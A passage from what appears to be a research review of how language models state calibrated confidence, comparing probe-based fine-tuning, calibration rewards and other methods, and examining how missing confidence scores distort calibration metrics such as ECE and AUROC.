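4. Fine-tune the base model, the version from before instruction and reasoning training, on 10,000 of these responses. For Qwen3-14B, errors on the confidence score counted three times as much as errors on other tokens.

In a second version, every response to a question gets the average of the probe's estimates for all 20 responses. The results for Qwen3-14B show gains in both calibration and discrimination (the figures leave out responses without a readable score):

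| Test set | Accuracy after fine-tuning | ECE, original | ECE, isotonic | ECE, fine-tuned | ECE, fine-tuned on averages | AUROC, original | AUROC, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 74.9% | 0.178 | 0.013 | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.825 | 0.928 |
| EntityQuestions | 29.1% | 0.529 | 0.267 | 0.090 | 0.077 | 0.812 | 0.881 |
| NQ-Open | 47.1% | 0.436 | 0.245 | 0.137 | 0.110 | 0.705 | 0.796 |
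| SimpleQA | 7.6% | 0.661 | 0.310 | 0.113 | 0.111 | 0.627 | 0.671 |
| Average without TriviaQA | 27.9% | 0.542 | 0.274 | 0.113 | 0.099 | 0.715 | 0.783 |

Ministral-3-8B improved by a similar amount. Its average ECE on the three new datasets fell from 0.634 to 0.140, or to 0.089 with the averaged estimates, and its AUROC rose from 0.636 to 0.783.

The fine-tuned Qwen3-14B was still much too confident on SimpleQA, given how hard its questions are. Its Brier score was 0.105, worse than the 0.070 it would have scored with a constant confidence equal to its accuracy, though nobody would know that accuracy in advance.

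### Why the probe's estimates work

Replacing the scores accounts for nearly all of the improvement. When Xi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on responses that kept their original scores, average ECE on the three new datasets was 0.522, compared with 0.113 for the full method. Removing the extra weight on the score tokens raised it to 0.129. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by about two percentage points with or without the new scores, so better answers do not explain the calibration gain.

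Surprisingly, a more accurate training target gave worse calibration on the new datasets. The model's observed accuracy on each question over ten samples differed from its accuracy on further samples by 0.08 (root mean square error), compared with 0.19 for the probe's average estimate. Yet a model trained on observed accuracy had an average ECE of 0.227 on the new datasets, twice that of the model trained on the probe's estimates.

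To find out why, Xi and colleagues separated how each target ranks the training responses from the values it assigns. They kept the ranking from one target and used the values from the other:

| Ranking taken from | Values taken from | ECE on TriviaQA | Average ECE on the new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed accuracy | Observed accuracy | 0.096 | 0.228 |
| Observed accuracy | Probe | 0.047 | 0.233 |
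| Probe | Observed accuracy | 0.075 | 0.145 |
| Probe | Probe | 0.024 | 0.113 |

The probe's values helped on TriviaQA, but they helped on new datasets only when combined with the probe's ranking. Rescaling has the same limit. Most of the ranking's benefit came from the model learning to state lower confidence on questions it almost never answered correctly.

A likely explanation is that the probe's estimate depends only on information in the model's activations, so the model can learn a general rule for it. Observed accuracy also varies for reasons the activations do not reflect, and the model can only memorize that part question by question. In line with this, models trained on the probe's ranking reproduced their training targets more closely. The experiment covers only Qwen3-14B and does not rule out other explanations.

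ConfTuner, an existing method, also produces scores that transfer, but it trains the final confidence score directly with a Brier loss instead of using a probe. In a single run on the same TriviaQA questions, it had an average ECE of 0.125 on the new datasets, slightly worse than the probe-based model, but a better AUROC (0.815) and Brier score (0.136, compared with 0.147). Its main drawback was that the final score often differed from the confidence given in the reasoning. Among responses that gave both, the gap was more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% for the probe-based model.

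### Limits of the probe-based method

The probe mostly distinguishes questions the model can answer from those it can't. Among different answers to the same question, it ranked correct answers above incorrect ones with an AUROC of only 0.65, no better than counting how often each answer appeared.

It also misses errors that the model makes consistently. Xi and colleagues repeated the procedure on MMLU and asked each test question with the answer options in four orders. The fine-tuned model was well calibrated overall, with an ECE of 0.023. But on questions where it chose the same wrong option in every order, it was right only 6% of the time and had an average confidence of 0.69. The original model's average confidence on such questions was 0.89, and the probe's was 0.67. A model can therefore be well calibrated on average and still make a group of mistakes that a confidence threshold would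 miss.

On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems that the original model answered 94% correctly, the TriviaQA probe ranked answers well (AUROC 0.864) but was poorly calibrated (ECE 0.398). The model's own stated confidence had an ECE of just 0.045 because it was always high and nearly every answer was right, but it ranked answers less well than the probe (AUROC 0.638). The fine-tuned model did well on both measures (ECE 0.053, AUROC 0.872), although Xi and colleagues claim calibration only for questions about facts.

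### Reinforcement learning with a calibration reward

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR, their name for the method that uses the reward for correctness and calibration introduced earlier, $y-(c-y)^2$. They used 20,000 training questions from HotpotQA, which supplies Wikipedia paragraphs with each question. They removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model often had incomplete evidence.

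On the ordinary HotpotQA test, RLCR had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correct answers. On six other datasets, average ECE was 0.21 with RLCR and 0.46 with the ordinary reward. The results by dataset vary much more than these averages suggest:

| Test set | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, ordinary reward | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, ordinary reward | AUROC, RLCR |
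|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.4% | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| MATH-500 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| GPQA | 39.5% | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| TriviaQA | 62.2% | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA | 90.8% | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The model trained with the ordinary reward has an ECE almost equal to its error rate on every dataset, as would a model that is always about 100% confident. It appears better calibrated than RLCR on CommonsenseQA only because 91% of its answers there are right. Damani and colleagues call this match between confidence and accuracy spurious.

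RLCR has a milder form of the same problem. It was best calibrated on TriviaQA, where its accuracy was close to the 62% it had on HotpotQA. If its calibration errors within each dataset were all in the same direction, its average confidence was about 15 points higher on CommonsenseQA (0.61) than on SimpleQA (0.46), while its accuracy was 79 points higher. The ranking improved on all six datasets, but only slightly on GPQA.

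The reward improved calibration more than asking the model to reason about its uncertainty did. Adding such reasoning to the model with the ordinary reward reduced average ECE on the new datasets from 0.46 to 0.39, while RLCR without the reasoning had an average ECE of 0.26. Training RLCR on mathematics instead of HotpotQA raised ECE from 0.06 to 0.10 on TriviaQA and from 0.34 to 0.54 on SimpleQA.

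*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) uses a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely than the Brier score, and also reports better calibration on unseen tasks. Damani and colleagues compared the two scores. In a small artificial task, a model trained with the logarithmic score learned to give invalid answers with zero confidence. This did not happen on HotpotQA, and the average ECE on the six other datasets was 0.21 with either score.

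Calibration rewards do not always change a model's confidence. Xi and colleagues tried a similar reward on the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B, and its average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 in their longest run. They did little tuning, so this is weak evidence against the approach. Confidence may have barely changed because the reward has little to reinforce when a model's sampled responses all state nearly the same confidence.

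### Stating confidence before and after reasoning

CALIBER, a method developed by Finlay and colleagues, has the model state its confidence twice. The first estimate comes before any reasoning, so it is trained to predict the share of the model's sampled responses to the question that are correct. The second comes after the answer and is trained to predict whether that answer is correct. When Finlay and colleagues trained both estimates together from the start, the first one collapsed to a few values. They therefore trained the first estimate alone for 400 of the 500 training steps on a model with 7 billion parameters, and for 100 steps on one with 30 billion.

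The training problems were all mathematics with numerical answers. The table compares CALIBER's second estimate with COREA-lite, which states confidence once, after the answer, and uses the share of correct responses as the target. The two methods had similar accuracy:

| Model | Test set | ECE, COREA-lite | ECE, CALIBER | AUROC, COREA-lite | AUROC, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | GPQA | 0.218 | 0.093 | 0.622 | 0.585 |
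| 7B | TriviaQA | 0.121 | 0.082 | 0.840 | 0.809 |
| 7B | SimpleQA | 0.464 | 0.296 | 0.657 | 0.669 |
| 30B | GPQA | 0.090 | 0.025 | 0.733 | 0.731 |
| 30B | TriviaQA | 0.183 | 0.111 | 0.868 | 0.857 |
| 30B | SimpleQA | 0.492 | 0.399 | 0.683 | 0.673 |

CALIBER had a lower (better) ECE in all six comparisons but a lower (worse) AUROC in five. Its scores were therefore closer to actual accuracy but usually worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, so a developer who only wants to filter out the least reliable answers would gain little from it. On SimpleQA, where both models answered about 5% of questions correctly, the scores were still 30 to 40 points off.

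Swapping CALIBER's two training targets shows why tests on new datasets are necessary. For the 7B model, the swapped version had a slightly lower ECE than CALIBER on the mathematics test (0.024 versus 0.028) but a much higher one on SimpleQA (0.529 versus 0.296). It also did worse on GPQA and TriviaQA.

### Fine-tuning tested on medical and legal questions

Training a model on several kinds of questions might make its calibration more general. In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B on a mix of exam questions, school mathematics and TriviaQA. To set the target confidence for each question, they sampled several answers, measured how often the most common one appeared, and looked up how accurate the model usually was at that level of agreement.

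They also trained a version on a second task, in which the model sees two questions and picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly. The table shows how well GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence worked on three kinds of questions it was not trained on:

| Test set | ECE, original | ECE, confidence task | ECE, both tasks | AUROC, original | AUROC, confidence task | AUROC, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
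| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Training on both tasks improved discrimination on all three datasets and calibration on the medical and legal questions. On TruthfulQA, expected calibration error (ECE) rose, but the increase was not statistically significant. Training only on the comparison task did not improve discrimination on any of the three datasets. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the gains came from changes in the model's stated confidence.

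These improvements are smaller than those on new questions from the training datasets, where ECE fell from 0.61 to 0.04 on the exam questions and from 0.42 to 0.08 on TriviaQA. Training on varied data did not remove this gap.

### What the results say about ambiguous questions

NQ-Open is the test set here known to contain many ambiguous questions (about half, by AmbigQA's labels), but it does not mark which ones they are. TriviaQA also has some. HotpotQA with paragraphs removed tests missing evidence rather than ambiguity.

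The results on NQ-Open suggest that something besides lower accuracy also disturbs calibration. After the probe-based fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B had its highest ECE on NQ-Open (0.137), even though its accuracy there was closer to its TriviaQA accuracy than on the other two new datasets. With the averaged estimates, its ECE was about the same on NQ-Open and SimpleQA. Ambiguity could be the cause, but so could the wording of search queries or gaps in the reference answers.

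Gaps in the references could explain the whole error. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence on NQ-Open was about 0.61, compared with a measured accuracy of 0.47. The two would match if the references left out 23% of the model's correct answers. Xi and colleagues also caution that their grader and the probe may fail on the same ambiguous questions.

None of the five experiments described in detail here tested on AmbigQA. DART did, but it also trained on AmbigQA. The closest evidence comes from Cole and colleagues, who found that Flan-PaLM's likelihood was much worse calibrated on AmbigQA than on clear questions, but they did not tune the confidence on either set.

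The methods would probably fail on AmbigQA in different ways. Steyvers and colleagues' targets depend on agreement among samples, so a model that knows two valid answers and alternates between them could learn to state too low a confidence under the any-meaning rule. The probe avoids this error because it is fitted to correctness. On the 13% of TriviaQA questions where its estimate was far above the frequency of the model's answer, that frequency understated accuracy by 0.38. But a probe trained on questions with one recorded answer has no examples of a confident answer that is right for one meaning and wrong for the one the user intended.

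Researchers could test this directly, without new training, by using the models already fine-tuned on TriviaQA in the comparison outlined earlier between AmbigQA's questions and their rewrites.

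## How often models state a usable confidence, and why it matters

Many results on stated confidence describe only the responses that contained a readable score. Xi and colleagues found that when Qwen3-14B answered NQ-Open questions, its confidence coverage (the share of responses with a readable score) was 72%. The other 28% of responses did not count toward its calibration error.

### Three kinds of coverage

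Confidence coverage is easy to confuse with two other measures. Answer coverage is the share of questions that a system answers instead of abstaining. Prediction-set coverage is how often a set of possible answers contains the right one. Methods that return such sets aim for a chosen rate, such as 90%.

| Measure | What it counts | How it can be high but uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence coverage | Responses with a readable score | The model writes "90%" every time |
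| Answer coverage | Questions the system answers | The system guesses when it does not know |
| Prediction-set coverage | Questions whose set contains the right answer | Every set contains dozens of answers |

One response can count toward some of these kinds of coverage and not others. Suppose someone asks how many career sacks Clay Matthews has, and a model gives the correct totals for both players without a confidence score. The response counts toward answer coverage but not confidence coverage. It also counts toward prediction-set coverage if an evaluator treats the two totals as a prediction set.

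Confidence coverage can also limit answer coverage. A program that releases only answers above a confidence threshold cannot apply that threshold to a response with no score. If it withholds those responses, answer coverage cannot exceed confidence coverage. For example, if confidence coverage is 72% and C@80 is 45% among scored responses, the program can answer only about 32% of all questions at 80% accuracy.

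### How missing scores change the results

Evaluators have good reason to check coverage before reading calibration figures. ECE, the Brier score and AUROC all need a confidence and a grade for each response, and replies to ambiguous questions often do not fit this format. A clarifying question contains no answer to be confident about, a list of answers may need a score for each one, and a refusal may not need a score at all. If such replies are more common on hard questions, leaving them out makes the test easier and can make a model appear better calibrated.

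Suppose a model gives 1,000 responses. Of these, 720 have a score, with a mean confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.70. The other 280 have no score and an accuracy of 0.40. The apparent overconfidence depends on what the evaluator does with the 280:

| Treatment of the 280 responses | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.80 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
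| Set their confidence to 0 | 0.58 | 0.62 | −0.04 |
| Set their confidence to 1 | 0.86 | 0.62 | +0.24 |
| Set their confidence to 1 and grade them all wrong | 0.86 | 0.50 | +0.35 |

The same responses can therefore make the model look slightly underconfident or severely overconfident.

The results for 0 and 1 differ by 0.28, the share of responses without a score. In general, if a share $m$ of responses has no score, replacing every missing score with 1 instead of 0 raises mean confidence by $m$ and leaves accuracy unchanged. The choice of replacement score can therefore move the average gap by at most 0.02 at 98% coverage, but by as much as 0.28 at 72%.

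Errors in opposite directions do not cancel in ECE, as they do in the average gap. If all 720 scored responses had a confidence of exactly 0.80, they would contribute 0.72 × 0.10 to ECE. Setting the confidence of the other 280 responses to 0 would put them in a separate bin and add 0.28 × 0.40. ECE would then be 0.18, although the average gap is only −0.04.

Replacing missing scores can distort AUROC even more. When all 720 scored responses have a confidence of 0.80, AUROC is 0.50 because the scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Setting the missing scores to 0 raises it to 0.63, because responses without a score are wrong more often. Setting them to 1 lowers it to 0.37. In both cases, AUROC measures only whether a score is present.

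Published results suggest that this kind of selection can change conclusions. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, calculate accuracy over all responses but confidence measures only over those with valid scores. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers. These are the results for its stated confidence on MATH-500:

| | Accuracy, all responses | Mean confidence, scored responses | ECE, scored responses |
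|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79.8% | 0.995 | 0.196 |
| After training | 85.2% | 0.997 | 0.059 |

ECE is at least as large as the difference between mean confidence and accuracy on the same responses. After training, the scored responses must therefore have been at least 93.8% correct, compared with 85.2% for all responses. This is possible only if at least 9% of responses had no score and those responses were wrong unusually often. Before training, the same calculation gives a minimum of 79.9%, which matches the overall accuracy, so there is no sign of selection.

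If the unscored responses after training had matched the scored ones in mean confidence, ECE would have been at least 0.145. Training reduced the published ECE by 0.137. Higher accuracy explains only about 0.05 of this, and the rest seems to come from which responses had a confidence score. A reader who saw only the two ECE values would conclude that rewarding correct answers had nearly solved the model's overconfidence on these problems.

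### Coverage on four question sets

Xi and colleagues report coverage for each dataset, based on ten responses to each of 1,000 questions. They asked the models to reason first, then write a final marker followed by the answer and a score from 1 to 100. A program looked for the score after the last such marker. The table shows how often it found one before any fine-tuning:

| Test set | Coverage, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Coverage, Ministral-3-8B | Accuracy, Ministral-3-8B |
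|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 98.0% | 72.9% | 95.7% | 66.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 90.3% | 26.7% | 95.0% | 20.7% |
| SimpleQA | 84.9% | 6.6% | 88.7% | 6.1% |
| NQ-Open | 72.3% | 44.0% | 79.8% | 37.0% |

Both models gave a usable confidence score least often on NQ-Open. Difficulty alone does not explain this, because they answered far fewer questions correctly on SimpleQA but gave a score more often there.

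Xi and colleagues trained a probe to estimate confidence from the model's activations, so its score does not depend on what the model writes. The probe scored nearly every response from Qwen3-14B on all four datasets. On NQ-Open, over a quarter of the responses lack a usable stated confidence, so a direct comparison between the probe and stated confidence covers different sets of responses.

To check whether missing scores affected their conclusions, Xi and colleagues recalculated their results under three rules:

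1. Use every response that has a valid score, as in their main results.
2. Use only questions for which every method in the comparison gave at least five valid scores in ten responses.
3. Use all responses and set missing scores to 0.

The second rule kept 989 of the 1,000 TriviaQA questions for Qwen3-14B but only 690 of those from NQ-Open. These are the resulting ECEs for stated confidence, before and after fine-tuning the model to state the probe's estimates:

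| Test set | Original: scored responses | Original: shared questions | Original: missing set to 0 | Fine-tuned: scored responses | Fine-tuned: shared questions | Fine-tuned: missing set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.178 | 0.177 | 0.182 | 0.024 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.529 | 0.531 | 0.493 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| SimpleQA | 0.661 | 0.665 | 0.545 | 0.113 | 0.114 | 0.104 |
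| NQ-Open | 0.436 | 0.423 | 0.410 | 0.137 | 0.124 | 0.162 |

The fine-tuned model was much better calibrated under every rule, so missing scores do not explain its advantage. The model's error on NQ-Open is less certain, ranging from 0.124 to 0.162.

Setting missing scores to 0 helped the original model on NQ-Open but hurt the fine-tuned one. Few stated scores are close to 0, so the responses without a score form almost their own bin. With coverage $c$, the new ECE is roughly

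$$\text{ECE}_{0} \approx c \times \text{ECE}_{\text{scored}} + (1-c) \times a_{\text{missing}}$$

where $a_{\text{missing}}$ is the accuracy of responses without a score. ECE therefore falls if this accuracy is below the error on scored responses, and rises if it is above. A badly calibrated model can gain from the rule while a well calibrated one loses.

The formula also gives an estimate of how accurate the responses without a confidence score were. For the original Qwen3-14B on NQ-Open, the published values imply that about 34% of them were correct, compared with about 48% of the responses with a score, so the questions that produced no score were harder on average. Setting the missing confidences to 1 instead of 0 would raise ECE from 0.41 to about 0.50.

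The second rule makes the comparison between methods fairer but gives no information about the questions it excludes. On NQ-Open, it excludes the 31% of questions where at least one method often failed to give a score. If many of these are ambiguous, the rule removes the cases needed for a test of ambiguity. Xi and colleagues treat this rule as their main check for selection bias and point out that none of the three rules explains why scores were missing.

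### Is ambiguity the cause?

Ambiguity is a possible cause of the low coverage on NQ-Open. About half of NQ-Open's questions are ambiguous by AmbigQA's labels, and a model that notices several meanings may give several answers instead of one answer with one score. Xi and colleagues found such replies among 200 graded responses they checked from several models and datasets. Five responses ignored the single-answer format, including long answers about who invented the CPU, which house is the oldest in the United States and when the next Olympic Games are, all of which could have more than one reasonable answer. In another ten, the model gave no answer and instead said it did not know, said the information was unavailable or rejected the premise.

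These examples do not establish the cause, because the check covered only a small part of the data and Xi and colleagues do not report whether the five long answers lacked scores. The models that Su and Cardie tested rarely asked clarifying questions or refused to answer, so unless Qwen3-14B behaves very differently, such responses probably account for little of the gap too.

Formatting can reduce coverage just as much. On the MATH-500 problems, which have a single correct answer, Qwen3-14B gave a readable score in only 69.9% of responses, even less often than on NQ-Open. Most of the other responses contained a score, but in a format the program could not read. The wording of search queries could also make a model less likely to follow the requested format, whether or not the query is ambiguous.

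Uncertainty about the facts may also contribute to formatting failures. When Xi and colleagues sampled responses from Ministral-3-8B to build its training data, these failures were concentrated in long responses that were likely to be wrong according to the probe. The median length was 2,064 tokens where the probe's estimate was below 0.2 and 399 where it was above 0.8. Long reasoning gives a model more opportunities to deviate from the required format. These responses were sampled at a higher temperature than the test responses, so the pattern may be weaker in the test.

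Nikas and colleagues asked models to state their confidence on AmbigQA. Missing or invalid output was a particular problem for Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning, both with the ordinary method and with DART. The questions were the same before and after, which suggests that fine-tuning interfered with the output format.

AmbigQA's labels can be matched to NQ-Open questions, which allows a more direct test of whether ambiguity lowers coverage. Qwen3-14B gave a score in 72% of responses on NQ-Open, compared with 90% on EntityQuestions. If ambiguity caused the whole gap and half the questions were ambiguous, coverage would be 90% on the clear questions and about 55% on the ambiguous ones. If coverage were near 72% in both groups, something else about NQ-Open would be responsible. Asking the disambiguated rewrites in the same format would help separate the effect of ambiguity from that of the topic.

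### Conventions in other studies

Karmakar and Chatterjee require at least 80% of responses to contain a readable score. This removes extreme failures, but a result at the cut-off could still change by up to 0.20 depending on what replaces the missing scores. The requirement can also leave few results to average. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, only two or three prompts per model met it.

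Applying the cut-off to each prompt separately matters because an average across prompts can hide a near-total failure on one of them. With one prompt, Mistral-7B almost never gave a readable score on some tests, but its average coverage across prompts would be a moderate 60% to 70%. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal also changed which combinations failed, so low coverage on one prompt does not mean that a model cannot state its confidence.

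Other studies replace the missing scores. In their work on semantic sampling, Wang and colleagues asked each model for up to 50 responses per question, averaged the stated confidence and counted any missing score as 100%. If 40 responses state 60% confidence and ten state none, the average becomes 68%. Counting missing scores this way makes stated confidence look worse wherever a model is already overconfident. It could also affect the comparison with sampling agreement, which does not require the model to write a score.

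The comparison between models has another coverage problem, because the results for Claude Opus 4.6 use fewer questions than those for the other four models. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and things, Claude's results use 499 questions, compared with 1,896 to 2,000 for the others. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, they use 1,486, compared with 2,005 to 2,128. Differences between Claude and the other models may therefore partly reflect which questions remained after grouping and grading the answers.

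Nikas and colleagues use a stricter rule for stated confidence, under which a response that lacks either a valid answer or a valid score counts as wrong with full confidence. In the example with 1,000 responses, this rule produces the largest apparent overconfidence, +0.35. It stops a model from improving its results by leaving out scores on difficult questions, but it penalizes a formatting mistake as heavily as a wrong answer given with full confidence. A fine-tuned model that writes fewer readable scores can therefore appear less accurate and less well calibrated even if its answers are unchanged.

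None of these replacement scores is right for every purpose. If an application shows an answer without warning that its score is missing, people may trust it fully, so setting the confidence to 1 is a reasonable worst case. If the application withholds the answer, people go without one but aren't misled by a confident mistake, so it is better to count the response as an abstention.

Ghosh and colleagues avoid replacement scores by comparing signals only on questions for which all of them are available. In their full test, stated confidence was usable on 1,166 questions and sampling agreement on 2,451. On these different sets of questions, the ECEs were similar, at 0.036 for stated confidence and 0.043 for sampling agreement. The difference was much larger on the 842 questions with every signal, where the ECEs were 0.037 and 0.070.

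The remaining 842 questions may be unrepresentative, however, because they come from only 10 of the study's 30 combinations of model and question type. A comparison on shared questions shows which signal worked better on those questions, but not how well either would work on everything a model might be asked.

### High coverage without useful confidence

Checking coverage first does not make it the most important measure of confidence. A model that always writes "90%" has full coverage, but its scores cannot separate right answers from wrong ones.

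Ghosh and colleagues asked the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, to choose one of five confidence labels. The model gave a readable response to at least 99% of questions but used essentially only the two extreme labels, "certain" and "no idea". They excluded its stated confidence from the analysis because the labels varied too little.

Numerical scores were often just as uninformative. The five models stated a confidence of 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 numerical responses (87%). Ghosh and colleagues also let the models pass on questions. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two and passing scored zero, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above two thirds. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated a confidence of at least 90. The rank correlation between the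 numerical scores and the five-label scores was only 0.13.

Developers can also raise coverage by enforcing a format. A program can restrict the tokens a model may write after its answer so that the output always ends in a number between 1 and 100. This guarantees a readable score, but the model may simply write the same number every time. Fine-tuning can have a similar effect, as the results from Xi and colleagues on MATH-500 show:

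| Version of Qwen3-14B | Confidence coverage | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 0.045 | 0.638 |
| Fine-tuned with its original scores | 99.6% | 0.081 | 0.718 |
| Fine-tuned with the probe's scores | 99.6% | 0.053 | 0.872 |

Both fine-tuned versions almost always wrote a readable score, so coverage does not distinguish them. The version trained on the probe's estimates was much better at ranking its answers. The original model had the lowest ECE, but this was measured only on the 70% of its responses with a readable score, and 94% of its answers were correct.

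Confidence signals that do not require a written score have high coverage almost automatically, but their values may not mean the same thing for every response. For example, if a model asks the same clarifying question in all ten samples, the agreement score is 1. This score measures how consistently the model asks for clarification, not the chance that an answer is correct.

A missing score can also be appropriate. If a model asks which Clay Matthews someone means, it has not yet given an answer that could be right or wrong. Requiring a score with every reply would penalize such questions or encourage made-up numbers. A refusal also contains no answer to score. "I don't know, 95%" might express high confidence that the model doesn't know, but a grader that marks refusals wrong would treat it as extreme overconfidence and "I don't know, 5%" as well calibrated.

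Xi and colleagues count explicit refusals as wrong when they calculate accuracy. This is a reasonable measure of how often someone gets a correct answer, but it makes refusals look like factual errors. SimpleQA's original grading scheme has a separate category for questions that a model did not attempt.

### What to report with coverage

The most useful addition is a breakdown of the responses without a score. Suppose the 1,000 responses in the earlier example consisted of the following:

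| Response | Number | Graded correct |
|---|---|---|
| One answer with a score | 720 | 504 |
| One answer without a score | 100 | 58 |
| Several answers without a single score | 60 | 54 |
| Clarifying question | 90 | 0 |
| Refusal | 30 | 0 |

The 280 responses without a score have an accuracy of 40%, but this figure is misleading because 120 of them were clarifying questions and refusals, which the grader automatically marked wrong. Of the 160 that gave one or more answers, 112 (70%) were correct, the same rate as for the scored responses. Leaving out the unscored responses therefore raised accuracy mainly by removing replies that the grading rule could not handle, rather than simply by removing harder questions.

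The breakdown also gives a fairer measure of how often the model states a confidence when it should. The model gave a score in 720 of the 880 responses that contained an answer (82%), compared with 72% of all responses. Evaluators should publish both percentages along with answer coverage, because a model could raise the first by refusing every question on which it would have left out the score.

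If a response contains an answer and a confidence score in an unexpected format, a better program can extract the score. If the model answered but never wrote a score, the evaluator can ask for one in a second message. Karmakar and Chatterjee collected all their stated confidence scores this way, but Mistral-7B's coverage was still near zero on some tests. Evaluators should report how many scores came from a second request, because changing the prompt can also change the stated confidence.

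Evaluators should report coverage separately for each dataset and prompt, and for ambiguous and unambiguous questions where labels exist. When many scores are missing, they can calculate the average gap between confidence and accuracy twice, first with every missing score set to 0 and then with every one set to 1. If a conclusion holds in both cases, the missing scores cannot change it. For example, the original Qwen3-14B is overconfident on NQ-Open even if every missing score is 0, because its mean confidence is still about 0.22 above its accuracy.

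Evaluations could reveal a model that writes "90%" every time by reporting the number of distinct scores, or the share of responses that give the most common score, alongside ECE, the Brier score and AUROC for the scored responses. Comparisons between models or signals should use the same questions where possible and report how many questions were excluded. On AmbigQA, they should also report exclusions separately for questions labeled ambiguous and unambiguous, because a comparison could exclude most of the ambiguous questions and still appear to test them.
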